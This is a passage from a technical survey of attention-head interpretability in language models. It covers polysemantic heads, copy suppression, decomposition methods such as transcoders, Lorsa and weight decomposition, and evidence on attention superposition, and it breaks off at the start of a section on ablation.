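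Luger and colleagues found other heads that do induction with loose matches, including matches between languages, between opposites, between "aunt" and "uncle", and between the first items of two lists. Most of these heads are in the middle layers, while induction heads in early layers often match exact tokens.

Whether the rhyming head encodes one relation or two depends on whether it matches repeated words separately from similar sounds. Two copies of a word normally sound the same, so sound alone might explain why the head matches both rhymes and repeated words. Words like "lead", which is pronounced one way as a metal and another as a verb, could help test this. If the head still matched the two uses, it would probably be using spelling as well as sound.

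### A head that suppresses attention within a set

Another head in the middle layers shows that a description can predict new cases almost perfectly and still leave out much of what the head does. Luger and colleagues noticed that its strongest attention mostly involved places, people and teams, and expected it to link things that belong together. But it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" and not from "Nets", the team Jason Kidd is better known for. In sentences they wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did.

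They then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all of them are in a certain country, although one is not. In 98% of cases, the head's attention from the country to the foreign city was stronger than to any of the other four. If the head's attention did not depend on where the cities are, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The researchers took the head's query for each country and its key for each city, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key.

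| Pair | Where | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Country and its own cities | Query and key | −0.47 |
| Country and cities elsewhere | Query and key | +0.01 |
| Country and its own cities | Residual stream | +0.17 |

A country and its cities have slightly similar representations in the residual stream. The head's weights reverse this, so a country's query points away from the keys of its own cities and is roughly orthogonal to the keys of other cities. The head can therefore attend to a foreign city just by lowering the scores of the matching ones. If four matching cities each had a score of −2 and the foreign one had a score of 0, the softmax would give the foreign city 65% of the attention.

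This mechanism, which Luger and colleagues call same-set suppression, also helps explain the attention from "Ivory" to an "a" that carried information about Zambia. That attention nearly disappeared when "Zambia" replaced "Ivory Coast". Most of the other 51 African countries kept more of it, but their median was only 0.27, compared with 0.87 for Ivory Coast, so a mismatch between countries can't be the whole explanation.

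When the researchers returned to ordinary text, many examples didn't fit the rule. Some had nothing to do with places. In others, the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. For many, it was hard to decide whether the rule applied. The researchers believe they have isolated only part of what the head does with places, and that the rule doesn't fully explain even the examples that involve them. The 98% result measures how well the rule predicts attention in sentences designed for it, so it doesn't show how much of the head's attention the rule explains.

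### Heads with one main job

The evidence for a single role across ordinary text is strongest for head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Copy Suppression* that this head mainly stops the model from repeating earlier words where they don't fit. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers its probability as the next word, which makes "war" more likely.

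Before this work, the head seemed to have several unrelated roles. In sentences about two people, it made the model less likely to predict the correct name, and in repeated random text it made the model less likely to continue the repeat. It had the highest score of any head in the model for both behaviours. Copy suppression explains both, since in each case the model is about to copy something from earlier in the text. McDougall and colleagues conclude that a component can seem to follow a task-specific rule when it is following a broader one.

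They tested the description in three ways.

- **Weights:** When the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most for 84.7% of the vocabulary. When the model is predicting a token, that same token gets the highest score for 95.7% of the vocabulary.
- **Strong cases:** They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head helped most, which account for half of its total benefit. Of these, 80% met their criteria for copy suppression.
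- **Ablation:** They disabled everything in the head's direct effect except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and only the part that lowered the probability of the attended token.

The ablated head changed the model's predictions 23.1% as much as removing the head's direct effect, so 76.9% of the effect counts as explained. The measure of change is the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities.

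The claim that most induction heads primarily do induction has less systematic support. Researchers who hold this view rely mainly on reading many random examples. They also point out that discovering a more precise rule, such as the need for several matching tokens, corrects the description of a head without adding a second function. Head 5.1 of GPT-2 Small fits this argument.

Kissane and colleagues also selected the positions in random training text where heads 5.1 and 5.5 attended strongly to some token. For head 5.1, most of these were induction with several matching tokens, and for head 5.5, most were induction with one. This is better evidence of a head's main function than tests on chosen cases of induction, because other kinds of strong attention could also have appeared in the sample.

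### How a head can look more unified than it is

A narrow sample or a loose description can make almost any head seem to have one job. If researchers had tested the answer selection head only on multiple-choice questions, they would have had no reason to doubt that its name described it fully. Selecting only the strongest examples can also make a head seem more specialized than it is. For head 10.7, copy suppression explains 88.1% of the head's effect in the 1% of cases where the head matters most, but 76.9% overall.

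The explained share also depends on the measure. When McDougall and colleagues used the average size of the change in the model's loss, the figure for copy suppression fell to 45%. When they applied the same ablation to other heads in the last three layers, it preserved more than half of the effect for many of them. Head 10.7 still had the highest share, but the ablation is clearly too lenient, so the 76.9% figure doesn't show that copy suppression explains that much of what distinguishes the head.

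A stricter version of the test recalculated the attention using only the direction in the query that represents the predicted word. This recovered 25% of the effect. The figure rose to 61% after the researchers included related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. They concluded that the head has other important functions. Yet in 39 of the 57 worst failures, the head attended most to a capitalised word, which suggests that the test missed some copy suppression. It is hard to tell from these results how much of the unrecovered effect comes from a second role and how much from an imperfect description of copy suppression.

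The induction heads raise the same difficulty. Kissane and colleagues counted only attention weights above roughly 0.3, so their sample would miss a role that a head carries out with weaker attention spread over many tokens. A head with one job would therefore look nearly identical to a head with one dominant job and a few minor ones.

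## Replacing heads with larger sets of simpler units

If a head encodes several relations, a researcher can try to replace it with simpler units that each encode one. Most methods of this kind train a large set of units to reproduce the output of a whole attention layer, while limiting how complex each unit can be or how many can be active at once. Researchers already do this for MLP layers with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input.

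Luger and colleagues call the units they hope to find "attentional features" and expect each to look roughly like an attention head. They suspect that the year-and-newline head would split into three of these features, while the answer selection head would remain a single unit of high rank. A good method therefore has to split the first head but not the second.

### The split-and-reproduce test

Luger and colleagues suggest starting with one polysemantic head. For the year-and-newline head, a researcher would look for the weights of three new heads, one for years, one for split words and one for line breaks. Together, the three should reproduce the original head's output.

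The new heads must together reproduce the original head's output, so that they don't leave out anything it does. Each must also isolate one behaviour, because otherwise one could copy the original and the other two could write nothing. Each new head also needs somewhere to attend when its behaviour doesn't apply, because softmax attention weights always sum to one. It could attend to the first token and write almost nothing from there.

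The year-and-newline head is a convenient test case because its three behaviours start from different tokens, so they rarely compete for the same attention. A head whose relations do compete is harder to split. In the first worked example, the query for "chased" gave scores of 2, 1 and 0 to "fox", "hunted" and "the". The next table shows the effect of giving the object term to one new head and the similarity term to another.

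| Attended token | Original head | Object head | Similarity head | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| hunted | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| the | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The average doesn't match the original because two terms in one score multiply each other's effect on the weights, while the outputs of two heads only add up. Training could find better weights than these, but if each new head responds to only one relation, the pair can't match the original in every context. A head can therefore encode two distinct relations and still fail the test, so a failure doesn't show that the head is monosemantic.

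Nobody seems to have published the full test yet. The closest results come from methods that decompose a model's weights. Most other methods replace a whole layer and don't check individual heads.

### A wider attention layer

The most direct approach is to train a new attention layer with many more heads, each simpler than the original ones. In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, described an attempt at Anthropic that they called an attention replacement layer. The new layer received the same input as the original and learned to produce the same output. A penalty on each head encouraged low rank in both the QK and the OV circuit:

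$$\big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\;\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1.$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and $W_{OV}$ is the product $W_O W_V$.

A calculation shows why $\beta$ has to lie in this range. Suppose a head combines four unrelated rules, such as "after 'keep … in', predict 'mind'", and each rule uses one direction in each circuit, with strength 1. Both norms are 4, so with $\beta = 0.75$ the penalty is $16^{0.75} = 8$. Four separate heads would each have a penalty of 1, for a total of 4, so the penalty favours splitting the head.

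Now suppose an induction head can match any of four words and copy any of four words. Its penalty is also 8. But any match can go with any copied word, so rank-1 heads would have to cover all 16 combinations, for a total penalty of 16. The penalty is therefore lower if the head stays whole. Splitting the first head would not reduce the penalty if $\beta$ were 1/2, nor would keeping the second whole if $\beta$ were 1.

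In theory, this is what a method needs to treat the year-and-newline head and the answer selection head differently. The team found some heads for specific rules of the "keep … in mind" type and some that seemed to do induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. They blame the training setup, which had many adjustable settings, was hard to scale to many heads and lacked a clear measure of which version was better. They still thought the approach could probably work, but not easily.

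### Keeping the original attention patterns

The same team then tried the easier problem of training a multi-token transcoder, which reuses the original heads' attention patterns and learns only what information those patterns move between tokens.

1. At each token, an encoder computes how active each feature is, as in an SAE.
2. Each feature moves to later tokens along its own fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns.
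3. At the destination, a decoder writes the feature in one fixed direction.

The contribution of feature $f$ at token $i$ is therefore

$$\Big(\sum_j \sum_k \ell_{f,k}\, A^{(k)}_{ij}\, a_f(j)\Big)\, d_f ,$$

where $A^{(k)}$ is the attention pattern of head $k$ and $\ell_{f,k}$ is the share of that pattern in the mixture.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clean attention patterns. One attended to whatever was out of place, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s.

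They also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The team took this as moderate evidence for head superposition. The evidence is indirect, since a mixture of patterns is also more flexible than a single pattern.

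*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) trains a separate encoder on the output of each head in CLIP, a model that links images with text, so that no feature mixes several heads. This is useful for listing the behaviours of one head, but a behaviour that extends over several heads will appear as several features.

None of these transcoders can show why a head attends where it does, because they take the already computed attention weight as input. In the first worked example, two words got the same weight for different reasons. A transcoder's encoder can distinguish the two words by their content, but its input doesn't include which relation produced the weight.

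Jermyn and colleagues tested whether what moves and where it moves could be studied as separate problems, which would be simpler. They trained an ordinary SAE and then learned which single head should move each of its features. These features were much harder to interpret than those of either kind of transcoder. Except when very few features were active, the reconstruction was also no better than the one-head transcoder's, and sometimes substantially worse. They concluded that the two problems are probably linked and that a unit should learn both together.

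### Thousands of heads with one-dimensional outputs

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), does learn both together. It replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads that have their own attention patterns. These small heads are called units here to avoid confusion with the original heads.

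A Lorsa unit computes queries, keys and a softmax like an ordinary head. But it reads only one number from each attended token and writes in only one direction:

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output} = z_i\, w_o .$$

At every token, the layer keeps only the units with the largest $z_i$. Giving each unit its own query and key weights would require too many parameters, so groups of units share one QK circuit.

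| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units sharing each QK circuit | 64 | 128 |
| Units active at each token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Many units have narrow, recognisable roles. When Llama completes "36 + 62 =", three units attend to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. In Pythia-160M, one unit completes acronyms and another continues number sequences. Gould and colleagues found both roles in a single head of Pythia-1.4B, but the two units are in different layers of a different model, so they aren't an example of splitting that head.

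He et al. compared how interpretable Lorsa units and SAE features are in Pythia-160M. GPT-4o described each unit or feature from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict its behaviour on other texts. In 24 comparisons across the layers, Lorsa scored higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. The units are therefore about as easy to describe as SAE features. The scores don't measure whether a description explains why the unit attends.

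They also estimated how much each original head contributes to each unit. According to the main text, about 25% of the units draw on several original heads, but the figures in the appendix imply about half. The appendix counts a unit as belonging to several heads if it takes more than one of them to account for 90% of it. In Pythia-160M, about a quarter of the units need two heads and another quarter need three or more, so the 25% may refer to only one of these groups.

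#### Why copying breaks up

Each Lorsa unit can change the size of the vector it writes but not its direction. An induction head that copies "mind" in one text and "bay" in another has to write a different vector each time. Lorsa therefore can't represent a copying head as a single unit and needs a separate unit for each word or group of words.

The units that He and colleagues list for Pythia-160M include separate ones for induction on "you", on "ve", on last names and on abbreviations. Three units in layer 6 share the description "abbreviations in parentheses". Luger and colleagues point out that multi-token transcoders and SAEs on attention outputs also split one relation across several units, and that this happens with succession as well as copying. Counting these units will therefore greatly overstate the number of relations in a layer.

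Grouping the units afterwards could help. Jermyn and colleagues found that the induction features of their transcoders formed clusters because they used nearly the same mixture of heads. The cluster sizes varied smoothly over a wide range, with no natural point at which to separate one behaviour from the next. The researchers had hoped to find small clusters for simple rules and large ones for copying.

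#### Why a shared QK circuit leaves the reason mixed

A group of 64 Lorsa units with a shared QK circuit is nearly the same as an ordinary head. The units have the same attention pattern and differ only in what they read and write. If the shared circuit responds to both objects and synonyms, each unit inherits both relations.

He et al. acknowledge that it is uncertain whether units that share a QK circuit can be understood independently. The units in some groups have related functions, but in other groups they have no clear connection. This lack of connection suggests that the shared QK circuit may still combine several relations, much as a polysemantic head does.

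The researchers wanted QK circuits of rank 1, but performance fell sharply when they made the circuits narrower than those of the original heads. When they kept the original query and key weights fixed, Lorsa failed to reproduce 12.4% of the variation in the layer's output, compared with 11.3% when it learned these weights from scratch. Learning new QK circuits therefore helps only slightly, and Lorsa can reconstruct the output well even when its QK circuits mix the same relations as the original heads.

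### Splitting the scores themselves

QK diagonalisation, another project of Jermyn and colleagues, tackles the reasons directly. It trains one set of features on a head's queries and another on its keys. The first query feature can interact only with the first key feature, the second with the second, and so on:

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_f a_f(i)\, b_f(j),$$

where $a_f(i)$ and $b_f(j)$ are the strengths of the two matched features. Training compares the attention pattern that results from these scores with the original one.

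The restriction avoids a search through hundreds of millions of feature pairs. Unlike the singular directions of $W_{QK}$, the matched features don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more than $d_{head}$ of them.

In the version with rank-1 features, the team struggled to match the original patterns closely while keeping far fewer than $d_{head}$ features active at once. That target is sensible because the singular value decomposition already reproduces the score exactly with $d_{head}$ terms.

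In almost every variant, about a thousand features accounted for nearly all of the induction behavior, and adding more made no difference. In most experiments on one head, the other features were never active. When the team trained on several heads at once, the other features were active but cancelled each other out, with half raising the scores and half lowering them.

Some induction features matched surnames, some matched syllables in words that start with "c" or "k", and some matched words for directions. But a thousand induction features aren't a thousand different relations, because a method that allows only one direction per feature splits induction on the query and key side, just as Lorsa splits copying on the output side.

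The team suspected that a reasonable number of rank-1 features might not be able to reproduce attention patterns, and moved on to features of higher rank. Luger and colleagues also doubt that sums of rank-1 heads can approximate every real head. They think most attentional features may need a rank of 2 to 6, which would still be manageable, but that some may need nearly the full head dimension.

### Decomposing the weights

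The methods described so far all train new units to imitate a layer's behaviour. Weight decomposition instead splits the model's own weight matrices into parts that add up to the original matrices. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which Goodfire released in April 2026, does this for a whole small language model with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters.

The method approximates each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$. Each piece reads its input along the direction $v_c$ and writes its output along $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, and their directions don't have to be perpendicular.

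1. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs at each token.
2. The training procedure switches off the other pieces, fully or partly and in many different combinations, including ones it has chosen to do as much damage as possible.
3. It adjusts the pieces so that the model's predictions stay the same while as few pieces as possible count as needed.

Testing many combinations prevents the method from splitting one mechanism into many near-copies. If a piece had several copies and only one counted as needed, switching the others back on would make the output too large. When the researchers provided between half and four times the usual number of pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

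The pieces also split the attention score. The interaction between query piece $c$ and key piece $c'$ contributes

$$(v_c \cdot x_i)\,\big(u_c^{\top} R\, u_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

to the score of a head, where $u_c$ and $u_{c'}$ are the parts of the two pieces that belong to that head and $R$ is the rotation for the distance between the tokens. The attention layer the researchers studied most closely had only 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use. This gives 720 interactions per head, which a person could realistically go through.

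One head in this layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. The decomposition separated this behaviour from a second one, in which the head attends to earlier boundaries in the text. Both behaviours use the same query piece, which is active at nearly every token, but they use different key pieces. The first key piece is also almost always active, and its interaction with the query piece is strongest for the most recent tokens. The second is active mainly at punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and its interaction with the query piece is strongest at longer distances.

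When the researchers removed the first interaction from the scores, every head that had attended strongly or moderately to recent tokens stopped doing so. This is good evidence that the interaction produces the behaviour. Removing the query piece would separate the two behaviours less well because both depend on it.

In another head in the layer, one query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with two key pieces, one for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are", but they often link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The two key pieces overlap in function, so it is unclear whether they represent one relation or two.

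The results don't yet pass the split-and-reproduce test, because the researchers separated parts of a head's score but did not build one head per behaviour and compare their summed output with the original head's. They did measure how well the decomposition reproduces the whole model. With all the pieces, the model's loss (its average prediction error) was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the pieces counted as needed at each token, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model had reached that level after about 8% to 12% of its training, so the selected pieces leave out a good deal.

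A piece can also be polysemantic. The researchers saw signs that some pieces take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input points along $v_c$ and the other when it points the opposite way.

#### Tying pieces to features

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) presents a method that connects each piece of a weight matrix to a feature in the model's activations. A single sparse code must reproduce the activations, as in an SAE, and also determines which pieces of the matrix are active. Training compares the result with the output of that matrix, not with the model's final prediction.

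One decomposition of GPT-2 Small split all 72 weight matrices into 442,368 pieces. In head 5.5, an induction head, it produced a query piece for names and a key piece for tokens that follow names. Removing this pair suppressed the head's induction pattern. In head 8.6, which attends to a repeated name so that later heads can avoid it, removing one pair from the weights suppressed most of the attention to that name.

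These experiments show that the head needs the pair for this behaviour. Showing that the pair isolates the behaviour would also require checking that the head's other behaviours remain intact. The decomposition was also too coarse in places. The key piece in head 5.5 stands for "token after a name", but the head must distinguish the token after "John" from the token after "Mary" to do induction correctly.

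Cao and colleagues also compared their method with Goodfire's on larger models. They showed a language model four texts on which the same piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Matrix | Cao and colleagues' method | Goodfire's method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, MLP input | 68% | 37% |
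| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 57% | 22% |

This suggests that Goodfire's method, at least as Cao and colleagues ran it, doesn't scale well to larger models. But none of the three matrices produces queries or keys, so the comparison doesn't show whether either method can separate reasons for attending in a large model.

### Changing the model to simplify its attention

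In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (December 2025) continue to train the model so that fewer attention links remain, rather than decomposing the original layer. They add a gate to every link between two tokens. The probability that the gate is open rises with the attention score. The head multiplies its usual attention weight by 1 if the gate is open and by 0 if it is closed.

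Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is under the limit and falls when the loss is over it.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention links that remain | 0.22% | 0.44% |

For GPT-2, which the researchers trained on sequences of 64 tokens, this leaves fewer than ten links per head in a sequence. The changed models are much easier to trace. On a task of copying a string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the changed GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 heads in the original. Across several tasks, the number of heads to trace fell by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5, and the number of links by 5.4 to 97.

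Each remaining link can still reflect several relations, because its score is a single sum over everything the query and key have in common. For example, the link from "chased" to "fox" could depend on both grammar and meaning. But a researcher has far fewer links to explain.

The main drawback is that an explanation of the changed model may not apply to the original. Similar loss means that the two models predict text about equally well, but they could do so in different ways. Draye and colleagues illustrate this with two small models that learned to add two-digit numbers. Both gave correct answers, but the ordinary one spread its attention over all the tokens, while the sparse one attended to the digits it had to add and any carried digit.

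Sparse post-training could also move a relation to another head or combine two that used to be separate, as happened when Voita and colleagues pruned a translation model. It also changes what the scores mean, because adding the same amount to every score in a row would now open more gates.

None of this matters to someone who plans to use the changed model in place of the original. Someone who wants to understand the original can use the changed model to form hypotheses. If the changed model has a head that links verbs to their objects, the next step is to test for that relation in the original, for example by finding a subspace with a balanced contrast and then swapping it.

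### Comparing the methods

The methods differ mainly in whether they separate what a head writes or why it attends.

| Method | What it separates | What it leaves mixed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention replacement layer | In principle, whole behaviours with their own QK and OV circuits | Unclear, because the results were messy | Difficult to train, with no clear measure of success |
| Multi-token transcoder | What information moves, and through which heads | The reasons for attending. Copying breaks up into many features | Needs training on full texts, and covers one layer at a time |
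| One encoder per head | Different outputs of the same head | The reasons for attending | Divides any behaviour that several heads share |
| QK diagonalisation | Reasons for attending, as matched pairs of features | Most of what isn't induction. Induction itself breaks up | Poor match to the original patterns when few features are active |
| Lorsa | Outputs, one direction per unit | Reasons for attending within each group of 64 or 128 units. Copying breaks up | Eight times the parameters of the original layer, with most units inactive |
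| Weight decomposition | Parts of the score, as interactions between query and key pieces | Behaviours that share a piece, and pieces that are too coarse | Decompositions of whole models exist only for small ones |
| Sparse post-training | Links the changed model needs from those it doesn't | Relations that contribute to the same link | The result describes a different model |

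## Relations shared between heads, and the limits of ablation tests

Most methods for separating relations work on one head at a time. If a relation is spread across several heads, such a method finds only a fragment of it in each, and a fragment can look like noise or like a different relation. Shared relations also make ablation harder to interpret, because the effect of disabling one head depends on what the others do.

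### Anthropic's toy model of 2023

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* explored this possibility with small one-layer transformers. The training texts were random tokens, except that certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than they would by chance. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C", such as "keep … in mind" or "keep … at bay".

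The researchers chose rules that share their first token and called them OV-incoherent. A single head can't handle these rules without errors. When the data contained more of these rules than the model had heads, the model spread each rule over at least two heads. The researchers therefore advised caution in studying any head by itself.

At the time, they didn't know how the models solved the task. Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* explained a simpler model with two heads, which are enough for many of these rules.

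1. The first head always attends to the current token and predicts the word that would complete the rule. After "in" it predicts "mind", whether or not "keep" appeared earlier.
2. The second head attends to "keep" if it is present and then writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and writes the opposite of the first head's output.

In the next table, an invented 5 stands for how much a head raises or lowers the score of a word.

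| Text | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | mind +5 | 0 | mind +5 |
| keep … at | bay +5 | 0 | bay +5 |
| in, without "keep" | mind +5 | mind −5 | 0 |
| at, without "keep" | bay +5 | bay −5 | 0 |

Ablation tests that use only texts containing "keep" would be misleading about both heads. Disabling the first head would remove the prediction of "mind", so that head would seem to detect the whole phrase, even though it never attends to "keep". Disabling the second would change nothing, although it is the only head that checks for "keep". Texts without "keep" would reveal its role, because disabling it there would make the model predict "mind" after every "in".

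Trained models don't separate the two jobs this cleanly, and the heads divide the rules between them. Still, once the researchers understood the algorithm, they were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right name for it, because the task had seemed to require more heads than the model had but required only two.

### Gated attention blocks and later toy models

Later in 2023, other researchers trained a one-layer model with four heads on five OV-incoherent rules. They counted a rule as belonging to one head if the model still preferred the correct word no matter which of the other heads they disabled. Four rules passed this test, and the fifth depended on all four heads.

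To separate the rules, they trained a replacement layer, called a gated attention block, to reproduce the original layer's output. It had eight heads instead of four. Each head computed a second, smaller query and key, then multiplied its usual attention weight by a gate, which was the dot product of this query and key, limited to values between 0 and 1. A penalty discouraged several heads from opening their gates for the same pair of tokens.

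In the replacement, each of the five rules belonged to a single head. The gates make this possible because they let a head write nothing, whereas an ordinary head always has to attend to something. For example, a head can open its gate from "in" to "keep", write "mind", and write nothing for any other pair.

The replacement produces the same output as the original layer but may use a different algorithm, so it doesn't show that the original contained five separate units. The researchers did not work out how the original layer computed its output. They also tested only toy models, and their penalty works within one layer, so it can't separate a rule that spans several layers.

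Another toy model shows how two heads can share a task when the current token is always the same. Each text contained exactly two signals from the numbers 1 to 4, and the model had to identify the pair. The two heads usually learned opposite priorities. In one model, the first head attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The second head used the reverse order.

Suppose the text contains 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3, which implies that there is no 2, so it can raise the scores of the pairs 3-3, 3-4 and 3-1. The second head attends to 4, which implies that there is no 1, so it can raise 4-4, 4-3 and 4-2. Only the correct pair gets support from both. (The trained heads followed this scheme only approximately.)

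A critic pointed out that one head with at least four dimensions could do this task by attending equally to both signals and adding up the evidence for each pair. One of the researchers later agreed that the model did not show superposition in the strict sense. As with Anthropic's first toy model, heads that seemed to compress too many functions were running an algorithm that nobody had thought of.

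The toy experiment with five artificial heads, from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), comes closer to the strict sense. The model received the five attention patterns and learned to mix them into two. It had to mix the five OV circuits in the same way. The learned mixtures formed a regular arrangement, much like features do when a small network represents more features than it has neurons. This depended on sparse OV circuits, and dense ones usually produced no sign of superposition.

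However, a real head computes its attention pattern from queries and keys, whereas this model received finished patterns and only had to mix them. The experiment therefore shows what compression across heads could look like, but not that trained heads compress in this way.

### Whether it happens in real language models

Jermyn and colleagues reported "significant evidence of attention superposition" in 2025. Their main evidence was that their transcoders worked better when each feature could draw on several heads. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected attention superposition but had no confirmed example in a real language model. Both groups are at Anthropic and have three authors in common, so their conclusions differ more because they were looking for different things than because they disagree.

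The 2025 result concerns reconstruction error. If the error falls when features can use several heads, the heads must have something in common, but this doesn't identify a shared behaviour or show that each head can't be interpreted alone. For example, BERT has one head that links adjectives to nearby nouns and another that links them to more distant ones. A replacement feature would be more accurate if it could use both, yet each head makes sense by itself. He and colleagues' estimate that about a quarter of Lorsa units draw on several heads is also indirect evidence, for the same reason.

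Jermyn and colleagues found a similar effect between layers. They trained one SAE on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and a separate SAE for each layer. For the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. They consider this significant evidence that attention represents some things across layers. But if both layers carried the same information, the separate SAEs would count every feature twice, which would also produce a factor of two, so the result doesn't show whether a behaviour is divided between the layers or repeated in both.

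Luger and colleagues describe two findings that would convince them. The first is a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when you view a few heads together. They exclude the heads that compute where to break a line, because each is interpretable alone. The second is a behaviour hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which appears to do something else when strongly active. A survey that keeps only a head's strongest attention would probably miss the second kind.

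In the best-documented case of sharing in a language model, from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a single pair of query and key pieces produces previous-token behaviour in several heads of the same layer. The researchers also compared what these heads copy and found that they mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, with about as much overlap as random matrices or slightly less. The parts they write to were slightly more similar. This weakly suggests that the heads together carry more information from the previous token than one head could, rather than serving as backups for each other.

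The same paper uses the term "head superposition" only for a layer that spreads its computations over a smaller number of heads. It doesn't apply the term here, because the example doesn't show that the layer does this. The example also doesn't meet the standard of Luger and colleagues, because a person could recognise the main previous-token head from its attention pattern alone.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a similar arrangement in a transformer trained on Sudoku. Many middle-layer heads concentrate on particular boxes, or on rows or columns of boxes, and several heads can cover the same region. These patterns are also readable, so they are evidence that heads share regions, but not that heads have hidden behaviour.

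### Independent factors in shared heads

Nobody knows in advance which computations the heads in a language model should carry out. An unreadable head might be polysemantic or part of a larger group, or the researcher might have divided the layer the wrong way. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at ICML in 2026, avoids this problem by training transformers on artificial data for which the correct computation is known.

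In *Transformers learn factored representations*, five independent hidden processes, called factors, generate the data. Each factor contributes part of every token, but the model receives only the combined token. Tracking every combination of hidden states would have taken 242 dimensions, but the model used about 10. It represented each factor in a subspace perpendicular to the others.

The ICML paper found that each head need not serve just one factor. Some heads specialise in one factor, some combine with others to handle one factor, and some contribute to several. The correct prediction determines the total that all heads together write to each factor's subspace, but not how much each head writes. How the factors are divided among the heads depends on the number of heads, the course of training, and how quickly and in what way old tokens lose their influence on each factor.

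*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski et al., 2025) showed that theory can predict both the attention pattern and what the head copies for a single process of this type. The theory also suggests when two processes might share heads. The next example follows a prediction that researchers published before running an experiment with two processes.

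Suppose a token's influence on factor A shrinks to 0.7 of its previous value with each step into the past. Its influence on factor B shrinks at the same rate but also changes sign at each step, so the multipliers are 1, −0.7, 0.49 and so on. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce the pattern for B. Two heads can, if one attends to tokens at even distances and the other attends to tokens at odd distances. The OV circuit of the odd-distance head supplies the minus sign for B. The same two heads can also produce the pattern for A, without the minus sign.

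The individual patterns don't reveal the factors, so the ICML paper introduces effective subspace attention. This is a single number for each pair of tokens and each factor, which combines the attention patterns of all heads with what their OV circuits write to the factor's subspace. A simplified version is

$$E^{(f)}_{ij} = \sum_h c_{h,f}\, A^{(h)}_{ij},$$

where $A^{(h)}$ is the attention pattern of head $h$, and $c_{h,f}$ is how strongly, and with what sign, the head's OV circuit carries information about factor $f$ into that factor's subspace.

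For a text of four tokens, let $c$ be 1.49 for the even-distance head on both factors. For the odd-distance head, let it be 1.04 on factor A and −1.04 on factor B. The last token then has these values:

| Distance | Even-distance head | Odd-distance head | Effective attention, factor A | Effective attention, factor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.70 |
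| 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | −0.34 |

Neither head corresponds to a factor, and either pattern would look odd on its own. The last two columns recover the correct rule for each factor. These columns would be the same in a model with three heads that used one for A and two for B, so effective subspace attention describes what is common to models that distribute the factors across heads differently.

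To apply this to a language model, a researcher would already need to know the relevant subspaces, and those subspaces would have to be nearly separate. The measure also takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information a group of heads moves but not which relation in the QK circuit made each head attend.

### Why disabling one head can mislead

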